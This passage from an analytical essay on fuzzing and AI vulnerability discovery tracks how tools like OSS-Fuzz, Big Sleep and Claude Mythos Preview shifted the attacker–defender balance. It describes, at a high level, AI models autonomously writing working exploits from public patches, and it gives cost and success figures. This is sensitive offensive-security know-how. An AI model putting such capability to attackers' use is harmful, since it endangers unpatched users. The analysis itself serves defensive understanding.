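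Tetsuo Handa, who was trying to get such bugs fixed, replied that an unfixed minor bug can hide a critical one. A fuzzer that keeps hitting the same early crash never reaches the code beyond it. Ding and Le Goues found that bugs also blocked further fuzzing in OSS-Fuzz projects. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these bugs, compared with 4 days for the rest.

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot use much the same technique, so they differ mostly in how bugs get repaired. Most OSS-Fuzz projects chose to join and had somebody willing to read the reports. Syzbot fuzzes the whole kernel, including parts whose maintainers have asked for the fuzzing to stop. The kernel was therefore closer to the earlier case of a team that can fix only so many bugs a month, and fuzzing on more machines would mainly have lengthened its list of open bugs.

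It is hard to tell whether the kernel's total number of flaws grew, because a rise in reports may come from better fuzzing of old code. One newly fuzzed file system produced 144 findings in 2024. Vyukov (2018), in *syzbot*, made a rough guess that every stable release contained more than 20,000 bugs of all kinds, and said the number was not falling over time.

A backlog like this can even help attackers. Unlike OSS-Fuzz's reports, syzbot's are public from the day they reach the mailing list, and they often include a program that triggers the crash. If nobody fixes the bug, attackers can use the report to skip part of their own search.

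Google has tried to reduce kernel developers' workload. In 2025, syzbot began testing proposed changes before maintainers accepted them, according to Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025) in *Syzbot BoF (2025)*. An early version had caught as many as 60% or 70% of the bugs that syzbot would otherwise have reported later. Google also started using AI to draft fixes. According to Nogikh (2026) in *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*, only nine had been accepted into the kernel by early August 2026, compared with about 1,500 new findings a year.

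### What fuzzers missed

Even maintainers who fix flaws promptly can fix only the ones that somebody has found. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious vulnerabilities in popular projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years.

The simplest reason continuous fuzzing missed bugs is that no harness reached the code containing them. In 2024 Google used a language model to write new harnesses for 272 projects, and these reached more than 370,000 lines of code that the old ones had missed. In one project that already counted as continuously fuzzed, the number of lines tested rose from 77 to 5,434.

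Coverage can also fall over time unless someone keeps writing harnesses for new code. The developers of mbedtls, an encryption library, kept adding code while the number of lines that fuzzing reached stayed almost constant, so the tested share fell steadily across 2,247 coverage reports. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage rose in some projects and fell in others, with no typical trend.

Other code has a harness but rejects nearly everything the fuzzer sends. Many file formats include a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. When a fuzzer changes a byte, the checksum no longer matches and the program rejects the file. As with the parser that compares all four bytes at once, a wrong guess doesn't show the fuzzer whether it is getting closer. Developers can switch off the check in the version they fuzz, but they first have to know that the check is blocking the fuzzer.

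Fuzzers also struggle with deep states, where a flaw appears only after a certain series of messages or with an unusual setting switched on. The fuzzer may already have run every line involved, but never in that combination, so the code looks fully tested. In cJSON, a small data-format library, Google's new harnesses found a flaw in a function that already had a human-written harness.

Fuzzers also need a visible fault to detect a bug. A program that lets a user in without a password doesn't crash, and a memory checker won't report an error. Fuzzing can find some logic errors if a developer writes a test that detects wrong answers, as when OSS-Fuzz found an arithmetic mistake in OpenSSL in 2017. But writing such a test requires knowing the right answer, which is much harder to automate than watching for a crash.

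Keller and colleagues compared the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in each project with that project's published vulnerabilities. Only 9.2% of the bugs were of the same type as a published vulnerability. This suggests that fuzzers and the people who report vulnerabilities mostly find different things, which means a low overlap in the search models. It does not mean that fuzzing misses 91% of vulnerabilities, since many of the bugs were not vulnerabilities and successful fuzzing should keep some types off the published list.

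Finally, many devices get neither fuzzing nor updates. OSS-Fuzz accepts only open-source projects, so the makers of firewalls, office routers and remote-access gateways have to test their own code. Devices that include open-source code may run an old version. In October 2023, Nogikh counted 421 open syzbot bugs in Linux 5.15, a version that developers support for years so that manufacturers can rely on it. At least 96 of those bugs did not occur in the newest kernel, probably because developers had fixed them there without copying the fixes back to 5.15.

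### Zero-days used in attacks

Google's yearly count of zero-days used by attackers has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, above its level in earlier years. The count includes only vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was available, a narrower meaning of zero-day than elsewhere in this history. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. If fuzzing had left attackers much worse off, they might have used fewer zero-days.

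The yearly count of exploited zero-days depends on how many investigators detect as well as how many attackers use. Suppose attackers use 160 in a year and investigators catch half, for a count of 80. If attackers later use only 100 and investigators catch 90, the count rises even though attackers have cut back by more than a third. Some of the rise around 2021 may have happened this way. Detection problems can also hold the count down. Charrier and colleagues think that attackers have become better at hiding, and that the count for network devices is probably too low because most of them cannot run the software that detects intrusions.

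The count can also rise because a target has become harder to attack. Breaking into a phone may now take a chain of three or more flaws, because getting past each layer of protection takes a separate flaw, and each flaw is counted separately. Charrier and colleagues give longer chains as one reason zero-days in mobile systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Investigators also recovered more complete chains in 2025, whereas they had often found only one part before.

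The mix of targets is more informative than the total number of zero-days, although detection affects both. Browsers, which companies fuzz more heavily than almost anything else, accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, well down from 2021 and 2022. Business products accounted for 43, or 48%, the highest share so far. About half of those were in security and networking products, where attackers often got in because input or logins weren't checked. Memory errors, the kind of flaw fuzzers find best, made up only about 35% of the year's zero-days.

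### Where fuzzing left the balance

Browsers are the best evidence that defenders won. Google had fuzzed Chrome continuously since 2011, and by 2025 attackers who broke out of its sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page, did so through flaws in the operating system or the graphics hardware. Fuzzing doesn't explain all of this, because browser makers also strengthened their sandboxes and rewrote some code in languages that prevent memory errors. No one has separated these effects. The success probably didn't spread to software as a whole, since the total number of zero-days didn't fall.

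The case that attackers moved elsewhere and paid more is easier to make. Business products accounted for a growing share of zero-days, attacks on phones needed longer chains of exploits, and in 2025 Charrier and colleagues for the first time traced more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to governments' own spying groups. Such companies can spread the cost of an expensive exploit over many customers. But attackers had not abandoned consumer products and operating systems, where zero-days rose from 42 in 2024 to 47 in 2025. Network devices would have been attractive in any case, because they sit at the entrance to a company's systems and are hard for defenders to monitor.

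Others think the contest stayed roughly level. The best-known version of this view is that fuzzing ended in "a stable equilibrium, a new floor", a phrase from a comment in Hacker News' *Vulnerability research is cooked* (2026). The thread discusses an essay that Willison (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, credits to the security researcher Thomas Ptacek. Ptacek almost certainly wrote the comment, since it defends the essay's argument as "my contention" and the conversation that follows mentions that the essay was written after an interview on the podcast he hosts with Connolly and Adrian.

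According to the comment, fuzzers produced a surge of new vulnerabilities, especially once organizations ran them on large clusters and settled on coverage-guided tools, but afterward the work of finding vulnerabilities looked much as it had before. This is an experienced researcher's impression, given without figures, and it describes how people find flaws rather than how often attackers succeed. Researchers could be as busy as ever while each exploit took them twice as long. The comment also mentions an unresolved problem, which is that fuzzers have left large piles of unverified crashes, and some of those in syzkaller's archives can be turned into real attacks.

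Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached a similar conclusion as a defender. Its April 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered* says the industry had "largely fought security to a draw". Mozilla had given up on removing every exploitable flaw and instead tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. Yet the post also describes security up to then as favoring offense, since an attacker needs only one gap in a large program. Mozilla had some reason to describe the earlier years as a stalemate, because it was announcing its success with AI. But it was also admitting the limits of its own work, which makes its account more believable.

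Attackers may have changed their targets and methods even if the result was a draw in this sense. There is strong evidence that fuzzing lowered the stock of flaws that fuzzers can find in well-maintained software, and that an attacker who used only a fuzzer was worse off there in 2025 than in 2010. The balance across all software seems to have stayed roughly level, because attackers could turn to neglected devices or pay skilled people to look for the flaws that fuzzers missed. However, that estimate rests on a count of zero-days, which could hide a large change in either direction.

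Fuzzers had made some bugs very easy to find, but finding the rest still took people who could read code unusually well, and there were few of them. Mozilla points out that a gap between what machines and people can find favors attackers, who can spend months of skilled work on a single bug, while defenders do not have the resources to examine a whole browser that way.

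## 2021 to March 2026: Early forecasts and the first AI finds

An AI system that could read code like a skilled person might find the flaws that fuzzers missed. In 2021, when AI was still poor at finding flaws, Bruce Schneier predicted in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, that such systems would help attackers at first and favor defenders in the long run.

The long-run forecast depends on testing before release. A software company could run the AI on its own code and patch the vulnerabilities it found before selling the product. Schneier imagined this becoming an automatic step in development, until people remembered software vulnerabilities as an oddity of the early computer age. In the earlier illustration, λ would then fall almost to zero.

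The short-run danger comes from old code, because attackers can run the same AI on software that is already in use, and often nobody can patch it. Schneier pointed out in an earlier essay, *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, that many internet-connected devices have no engineers to write patches and no means of installing them. These devices stay vulnerable until their owners throw them away. If owners replace 10% of the remaining devices each year, replacing half of them takes more than six years.

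A company can remove only the flaws that its current AI can find. If a much better model appears a year after the company releases its code, attackers can use that model to search the code for flaws the earlier one missed. The dangerous period could therefore return with each big improvement in AI, unless defenders get the better models first.

### Language models write harnesses

AI's first contribution was more modest. In August 2023 Google reported that a language model could write some of the harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, which people had been writing by hand. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) estimates that the service tested only about 30% of an average project's code.

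A separate tool first picks out promising code that fuzzing barely reaches. Google's system puts this code into a prompt, along with information about the project, and the model writes a harness. If the harness doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. When a harness compiles, the system runs it and measures how much new code the fuzzer reaches. In tinyxml2, a library for reading XML files, the share of the code reached by fuzzing rose from 38% to 69%. Google thought doing this by hand would have taken at least a day for tinyxml2 and several years for all the projects in OSS-Fuzz.

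One of the model's harnesses led the fuzzer to a known OpenSSL flaw. Like Böck's test with Heartbleed, this showed only that the method could have found the flaw. By November 2024 Google had found 26 new vulnerabilities with this method, all in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was another OpenSSL flaw, probably about 20 years old, which Google believed no existing human-written harness could have exposed. A fix came out 30 days after the flaw was reported.

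OSS-Fuzz had been finding about 26 vulnerabilities in an average week, so the number itself was small. The more important result was that fuzzers could still find some of the old flaws once a person or an AI wrote the right harness. But the fuzzer still did the searching, so this use of AI did little to help find flaws that cause no visible fault.

### Big Sleep reads the code

In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (November 2024), Schneier repeated his forecast that new software would be secure, but added, "We're not even remotely there yet." He then updated the post to mention that a Google language model had just found an exploitable zero-day.

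The model was part of Big Sleep, a joint project of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that attackers kept using flaws closely related to ones that developers had already patched. Fuzzing was missing these related flaws, and attackers could find them by hand with little effort. The Big Sleep team therefore gave its AI agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related mistakes in the current code. The agent could browse the source code and run SQLite in a debugger.

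In the successful run, the agent read one of the changes and identified a possible flaw in how SQLite handled certain conditions in database queries. It tried to adapt one of the developers' tests, but the test needed a component that wasn't installed. The agent chose a built-in substitute that generates series of numbers and wrote a query that used it. The query crashed SQLite, though not quite where the agent had predicted.

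The agent then worked out the cause. SQLite normally refers to a column by a number from zero upward, but it uses −1 for a row's own identifier. One function didn't handle −1, so it wrote to memory just before the start of a list. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release, so attackers never had a chance to use it against ordinary users. Schneier hoped AI would eventually catch flaws in all new code before release.

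OSS-Fuzz had missed the flaw because its harness left out the component that generates series. The Big Sleep team then ran AFL on a version that included it, and AFL found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. That was a small test, which would have cost $7.50 at the 5 cents per core-hour assumed earlier. AFL is also badly suited to database queries, since SQLite rejects most randomly altered ones as invalid. The team thought that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as its agent. Big Sleep's find is good evidence that a model could search differently from a fuzzer, but not that it could search better.

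### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a much larger test. Its AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that could find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2024 semifinal, according to DARPA (2024), the systems found 22 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 15 of them. They also found one real bug in SQLite, which gave the Big Sleep team the idea of testing that program. Seven of the 42 teams advanced to the August 2025 final.

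*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team in the final received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits. The systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on real open-source programs. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change. The organizers planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that they would not be in a model's training data. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch, with less for late answers and a penalty for too many wrong ones.

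Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later raised that count to 25. To see how much AI had added, they ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours on the harnesses that led to planted flaws.

| Planted flaws | In C programs | In Java programs | Total |
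|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach of the ordinary fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

More than half of the flaws were therefore within reach of older methods, partly because the organizers had made some easy to find in order to test patching. Some of the other 22 that the teams found could be reached only through compressed data or encoded text, and others required a valid PDF or spreadsheet file. Random changes to an input almost never meet such requirements, but a language model can read the code and write an input that does. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that pointed the system to a recent code change. Defenders can search every change this way before release, although attackers can also read the changes to open-source programs.

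Patching was less reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave two existing AI agents the planted flaws along with inputs that triggered them. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, even though all of these had passed the automatic tests. Some stopped the crash without fixing the underlying mistake. The two top teams did better in the final, where about 84% and 79% of their patches were correct, but two other teams got fewer than a third right. DARPA's average of 45 minutes to submit a patch doesn't include the human review that these error rates make necessary, or the time users take to install the patch.

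DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the average cost of one successful submission, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Dividing that by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw. Running a single system would probably cost less per flaw, since the seven teams often found the same ones.

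The rules required finalists to release their systems to the public. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had used them to find 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest, and Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Attackers could use the public systems without first persuading anyone else to adopt them.

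### Forecasts from 2025

Slow adoption by defenders was central to several forecasts from that year. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), from Berkeley and two other Californian universities, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Like Schneier, they thought the balance could later tip toward defenders, but only with a coordinated effort including safer software design and early access to new models. They noted that hospitals took an average of 471 days to install fixes, and they knew of no research on using AI to speed this up.

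Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this argument but disputes the overall case for an attacker advantage. If each of an AI system's attempts at an exploit has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, and the failures may do the attacker little harm. A hospital whose AI writes correct patches 95% of the time still has to check every patch, because one in 20 might leave the flaw open or break something important.

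Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, left open whether AI would favor attackers or defenders. In the longer study behind this policy brief, Lohn examined how AI might change nine common arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. He expected AI to create more products, and more complicated ones, for defenders to protect, but also to help them design software with fewer flaws. The first effect raises λ and the second lowers it, so the direction of the long-run change was unclear.

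*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, puts the stages in the opposite order. It argues that AI had mostly helped defenders until then, but that newer models might help attackers more, partly because the best models are becoming more expensive to run. This conflicts with Schneier's forecast less than it seems to, because the defenders' early gains came from older kinds of AI that helped them respond to attacks and handle more routine work, while Schneier was writing about AI that finds flaws.

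Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, thought that such forecasts took too little account of differences among defenders. Google can test its code with the newest AI and install patches quickly. Many other companies, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", run old software and have hardly any security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

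Many of these companies have been safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Criminals won't bother with an attack that takes $5,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $2,000 on average, but they will if AI cuts the cost to $500. Murphy and Stone expect most trailing-edge organizations to invest in defense only after attackers have done them serious damage. For such a company, the short run lasts until it changes its habits, even if the newest software has few flaws left.

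### A contest between AI agents

Balassone and colleagues tried to test the claim that AI favors attackers. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing security skills. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its machine's services stopped working.

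Attacking agents broke into the opposing machine in 13 of 46 attempts (28%). Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 (54%), but they often broke something else, for example by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. They patched a flaw and kept every service fully available in only 11 cases (24%), and in seven of those (15% of the total) they also kept the attacker out. Neither the 24% nor the 15% differed significantly from the attackers' 28%.

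The near parity is weak evidence, partly because there were so few matches. Under the availability rule, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers, who often needed several steps to get full control. Defenders had the passwords to their machines and started at the same moment as the attackers, without having to wait for a vendor's patch or a manager's approval.

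Those conditions leave out the delays that most worried Guo and colleagues and Murphy and Stone. The contest suggests that AI was not inherently much better at attacking than at defending when both sides reacted equally fast. It does not show what happens when one side has a 471-day delay, or whether repeated use of AI eventually leaves fewer flaws to find.

### Finding without exploiting

By early 2026, the best models had become much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, as well as 22 in the Firefox browser. They then gave the model the Firefox flaws and asked it to write exploits that could read and change a file on the target computer.

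The model exploited only two of the flaws in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 altogether. Both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox and some other protections. The researchers estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as writing an exploit for it.

This gap favored defenders because they can usually fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. A developer can often find the flaw from an input that crashes the program. An attacker with the same input still has to turn the crash into control of the machine and get past any other protections.

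In the earlier illustration, now let *a* be the share of the stock for which attackers obtain a working exploit each month. Suppose AI raises δ from 0.05 to 0.5, while *a* stays at 0.01 because exploits are as hard to write as before. The stock still falls from 200 flaws to 20, and attackers get one new exploit every five months instead of two a month. If AI later makes them ten times as productive at writing exploits, they return to two a month. The delay helps defenders, because with the old stock still in place attackers would have had a spike of 20 a month.

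Some attackers did not need AI to write their exploits. Murphy and Stone cite the RAND study of one group's private stockpile, in which skilled people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. A government or a spyware company could use a model to find flaws and have its own staff write the exploits. Some flaws also take almost no work to exploit, such as a login page that accepts an empty password. The gap therefore mainly held back unskilled attackers targeting well-protected software.

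Defenders also needed the gap to last until users had installed the fixes. Mozilla could send most of its Firefox fixes to hundreds of millions of people in a single update, but Lohn and Jackson found that installation was much slower for software in general. Ben Asher and colleagues thought the gap was unlikely to last very long. The following month, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

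## April to October 2026: The argument that AI will follow the course of fuzzing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the general public. Carlini and colleagues published their test results the same day. Unlike Claude Opus 4.6, the new model was good at exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

### What the tests found

One test repeated the Firefox experiment, using flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 181 attempts, though not with 181 separate flaws, and got partial control in 29 more. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, and the exploits attacked the engine without the browser's sandbox around it. In a separate case, however, the model combined four flaws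 in a browser and escaped the sandbox too.

Carlini and colleagues also ran their models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model got one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, an ordinary crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs and caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. Ten successes in roughly 7,000 tries is a low rate, but an attacker may need only one, and OSS-Fuzz was already testing these projects.

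The best-known example comes from FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. A video frame is divided into slices, usually a handful. FFmpeg numbers the slices, but used one large number to mark positions that belong to no slice. In a frame with more than 65,000 slices, a real slice would get that number, and the program would confuse the two. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Small random changes to ordinary videos hardly ever produce such a frame, but someone reading the code can notice that nothing limits the number of slices.

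The FFmpeg flaw was not very dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a flaw's age shows only that nobody had patched it, since somebody may have known about it and kept quiet. The case is still good evidence that a model can find flaws in well-fuzzed code that years of fuzzing missed.

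The search was simple. The model first rated a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain flaws. Many copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report, and a final copy filtered out reports that were valid but trivial. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash a machine over the network.

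Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that this figure left out how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, partly answered this objection. By then, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated as high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were in fact high or critical.

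### The argument and the head start

Carlini and colleagues compare these results with the history of fuzzing. Their argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

- Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster when people first ran them on a large scale, but later became an essential tool for defenders.
- Language models that find flaws resemble fuzzers in the ways that produced this outcome.
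- Language models will therefore help defenders more than attackers in the end, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

They mostly assume the resemblance. Their main reason is that defenders will direct their resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code ships. They also say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

Anthropic therefore gave the model first to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, through a program called *Project Glasswing*. On the program's page, Anthropic describes this as giving defenders "a head start". The aim was to let them fix the old flaws in the most important software before attackers had a similar model.

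Early access to a tool helps defenders much less if they cannot keep up with repairs. In the earlier illustration, 180 surplus flaws in old code give attackers 36 extra finds if both sides get the tool on the same day. If defenders get it three months earlier, they clear seven-eighths of the surplus first, and attackers make only 4 or 5 extra finds. But if defenders can make at most 20 fixes a month, the same head start only reduces the extra finds from 172 to 121.

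It is unclear how long the head start lasted. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Schneier thought they already did. In his May essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he wrote that Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, to be about as capable.

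He also noted that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced Anthropic's published findings with smaller and cheaper models. This is weaker evidence because, as Zalewski said about Heartbleed, a flaw is much easier to find once someone has announced it. Pesoli and colleagues also distinguish rediscovering a known flaw from finding one in a large program without being told where to look.

### Did fuzzing favor defenders?

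The history of fuzzing does not fully support this argument's premise. Carlini and colleagues say that large-scale fuzzing helped attackers, but they give no figures. Defenders later benefited in browsers and other well-maintained programs, but it is unclear whether they benefited across all software.

Carlini and colleagues themselves describe the past twenty years as "a relatively stable security equilibrium" in which attacks kept much the same shape as in 2006. If so, fuzzing roughly restored the old balance between attackers and defenders and did not shift it toward defenders. Fuzzing may have helped more than this suggests, since the amount of software grew enormously over those years and security could have become much worse. But if AI only repeats what fuzzing did, security will probably go through a difficult transition and then return to roughly its old level.

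### What AI shares with fuzzing

For AI to do better than that, defenders have to make good use of two advantages they also have with fuzzers. One is that developers can search their code before anyone else has it, which lowers λ in the earlier illustration. By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to check code before release, according to Anthropic.

AI may also reduce a related advantage that companies get from keeping their source code secret after release. AddressSanitizer helped makers of closed-source programs more than outsiders because it required the source. Mythos Preview can work from the finished program without the source, although the published examples give little idea of how much harder that is. Attackers still have no access to unreleased code.

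The other advantage is that one fix protects everyone who installs it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on the day of the Mythos announcement, Schneier imagines defenders sharing discoveries so that each pays only part of the cost. He adds that attackers can also spread their costs by using one flaw against many targets.

AI also produces better bug reports than a fuzzer, which may speed up repairs. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes AFuzz, a tool that explains how it found each bug and what the bug could do. AFuzz reported one bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, a day after V8's own fuzzers had found it, but a developer still thanked the researchers because the fuzzers had given no explanation. Linux kernel developers also dealt with more of syzbot's reports when the reports included more information about the crash.

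### Where the comparison fails

A fuzzer stops at a crash, and somebody with rare skills has to turn the crash into an attack. Mythos Preview can often do that step too. This is especially dangerous just after a patch comes out, because attackers can use the published fix to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Lohn and Jackson had pointed to this danger with their patching model. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits without help, given only a known flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. One of them took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while skilled researchers used to need days or weeks.

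Schneier's view of this shifted within weeks. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, from April 13, he thought that finding and fixing a flaw was easier for AI than finding and exploiting one, though he expected this advantage for defenders to shrink. In his May essay, he thought that finding and exploiting seemed easier than finding and fixing. The two statements are compatible if fixing means changing the code in the first and getting the change onto people's machines in the second. Changing the code is a task for a model, but getting the change onto machines also depends on administrators, customers and old hardware.

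A maintainer who sees a working exploit knows at once that the flaw matters, and Pesoli and colleagues expect defenders to use exploits mainly to decide which flaws to repair first. That saves defenders time, but attackers gain much more from being able to produce exploits, since an exploit is what they are after.

Fixing bugs has not sped up as much as finding them. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Yet by May 22 maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Such a patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The count was also low because most of the reports were still well within the usual 90-day deadline and some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it.

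Companies that search their own code seem to have less trouble fixing flaws. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could change their own code directly, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source code has to persuade a volunteer to look at it. *Agentic Fuzzing* describes the resulting imbalance, in which attackers can automate their search while defenders still need people to check each repair, and projects with little money suffer most.

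AI also requires much less expertise than fuzzing. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. This helps defenders too, since a small company can now search its own code for vulnerabilities without hiring a specialist. But defenders still need someone to judge whether a patch will break the product, which attackers don't have to worry about.

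The number of attackers can therefore grow. Because attackers with the same model will often find the same flaws, ten times as many attackers would not find ten times as many flaws. But they could use the flaws they find against far more victims, including small organizations that skilled attackers never bothered with.

### A transition that starts again

AI may differ from fuzzing most in its pace of improvement. Defenders had years to adapt to each advance in fuzzing, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, then 271 more that an early version of Mythos Preview found. A more thorough search probably explains some of the increase, but the earlier search had clearly missed vulnerabilities that a better model could find.

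Suppose that in the earlier illustration, a new model arrives every four months and makes another 180 old flaws findable. Defenders who remove half of the stock each month nearly clear each batch before the next arrives. But attackers still find 36 extra flaws per batch, or 9 a month, so they average 11 a month indefinitely instead of returning to 2. If defenders can make only 20 fixes a month and 10 of those go to new flaws, they can fix only 40 old flaws in the four months between batches of 180, so the transition never ends.

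The outcome is much better if the batches shrink. If each is half the size of the one before, attackers make 36 extra finds from the first batch, 18 from the second and at most 72 in total, however many models follow. They then return to 2 finds a month. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many old flaws each new model finds in code that earlier models have already searched.

Some researchers would rather remove whole classes of flaws, which even a better model could not then find. NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* summarizes the position of Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson, who argue that automated patching alone cannot counter AI attacks that cost less than a dollar. They recommend sandboxes, programming languages that prevent memory errors, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

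These protections have gaps. Mythos Preview found a memory error in software that separates cloud customers from one another, even though the software was written in a memory-safe language. Such languages let programmers switch off the checks where code has to deal directly with the hardware, and the error was in one of those places. Still, a few unchecked passages are much easier to search thoroughly than a whole program.

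### Are the flaws finite?

Mozilla expects the batches to shrink to nothing. Its April post says that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are becoming able to find them all. Its developers had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not, and had seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found. They conclude that the model has closed the gap between machines and skilled people that used to favor attackers.

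Mozilla also doubts that later models will discover flaws beyond human understanding, because Firefox's complexity is not arbitrary. People designed the browser in separate parts so that they could reason about whether each part was correct.

This argument is stronger for Firefox than for software in general, since few programs have had so many capable people working on their security. Even if the number of flaws is finite, it can still be large, and it changes as developers add code. Mozilla could compare the model's findings with flaws that people already knew how to find, but not with flaws that both people and the model had missed.

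Mozilla concedes part of this in a footnote to its post. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs may grow as fast as the tools improve, or faster. Mozilla therefore wants developers to keep critical software understandable to people. This is difficult because AI also makes it tempting to produce code that nobody has read.

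### From sparse to dense searching

Another version of the optimistic case concerns how much of the code each side covers. When skilled people are scarce, attackers and defenders each examine only a small part of a huge amount of code. They seldom find the same flaws, so attackers can keep using most of the ones they find. Fuzzing only partly changed this, because somebody had to write a harness for each part of a program. An AI model needs far less preparation, so defenders can have it read nearly all the code. If they find almost every flaw, attackers will have very few left to use.

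Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how thorough the search has to be. In the table, both sides find the same share of a program's 100 flaws, and each side finds a random selection.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only attackers have found |
|---|---|
| 12.7% | 11 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 75% | 19 |
| 87.3% | 11 |
| 95% | 5 |

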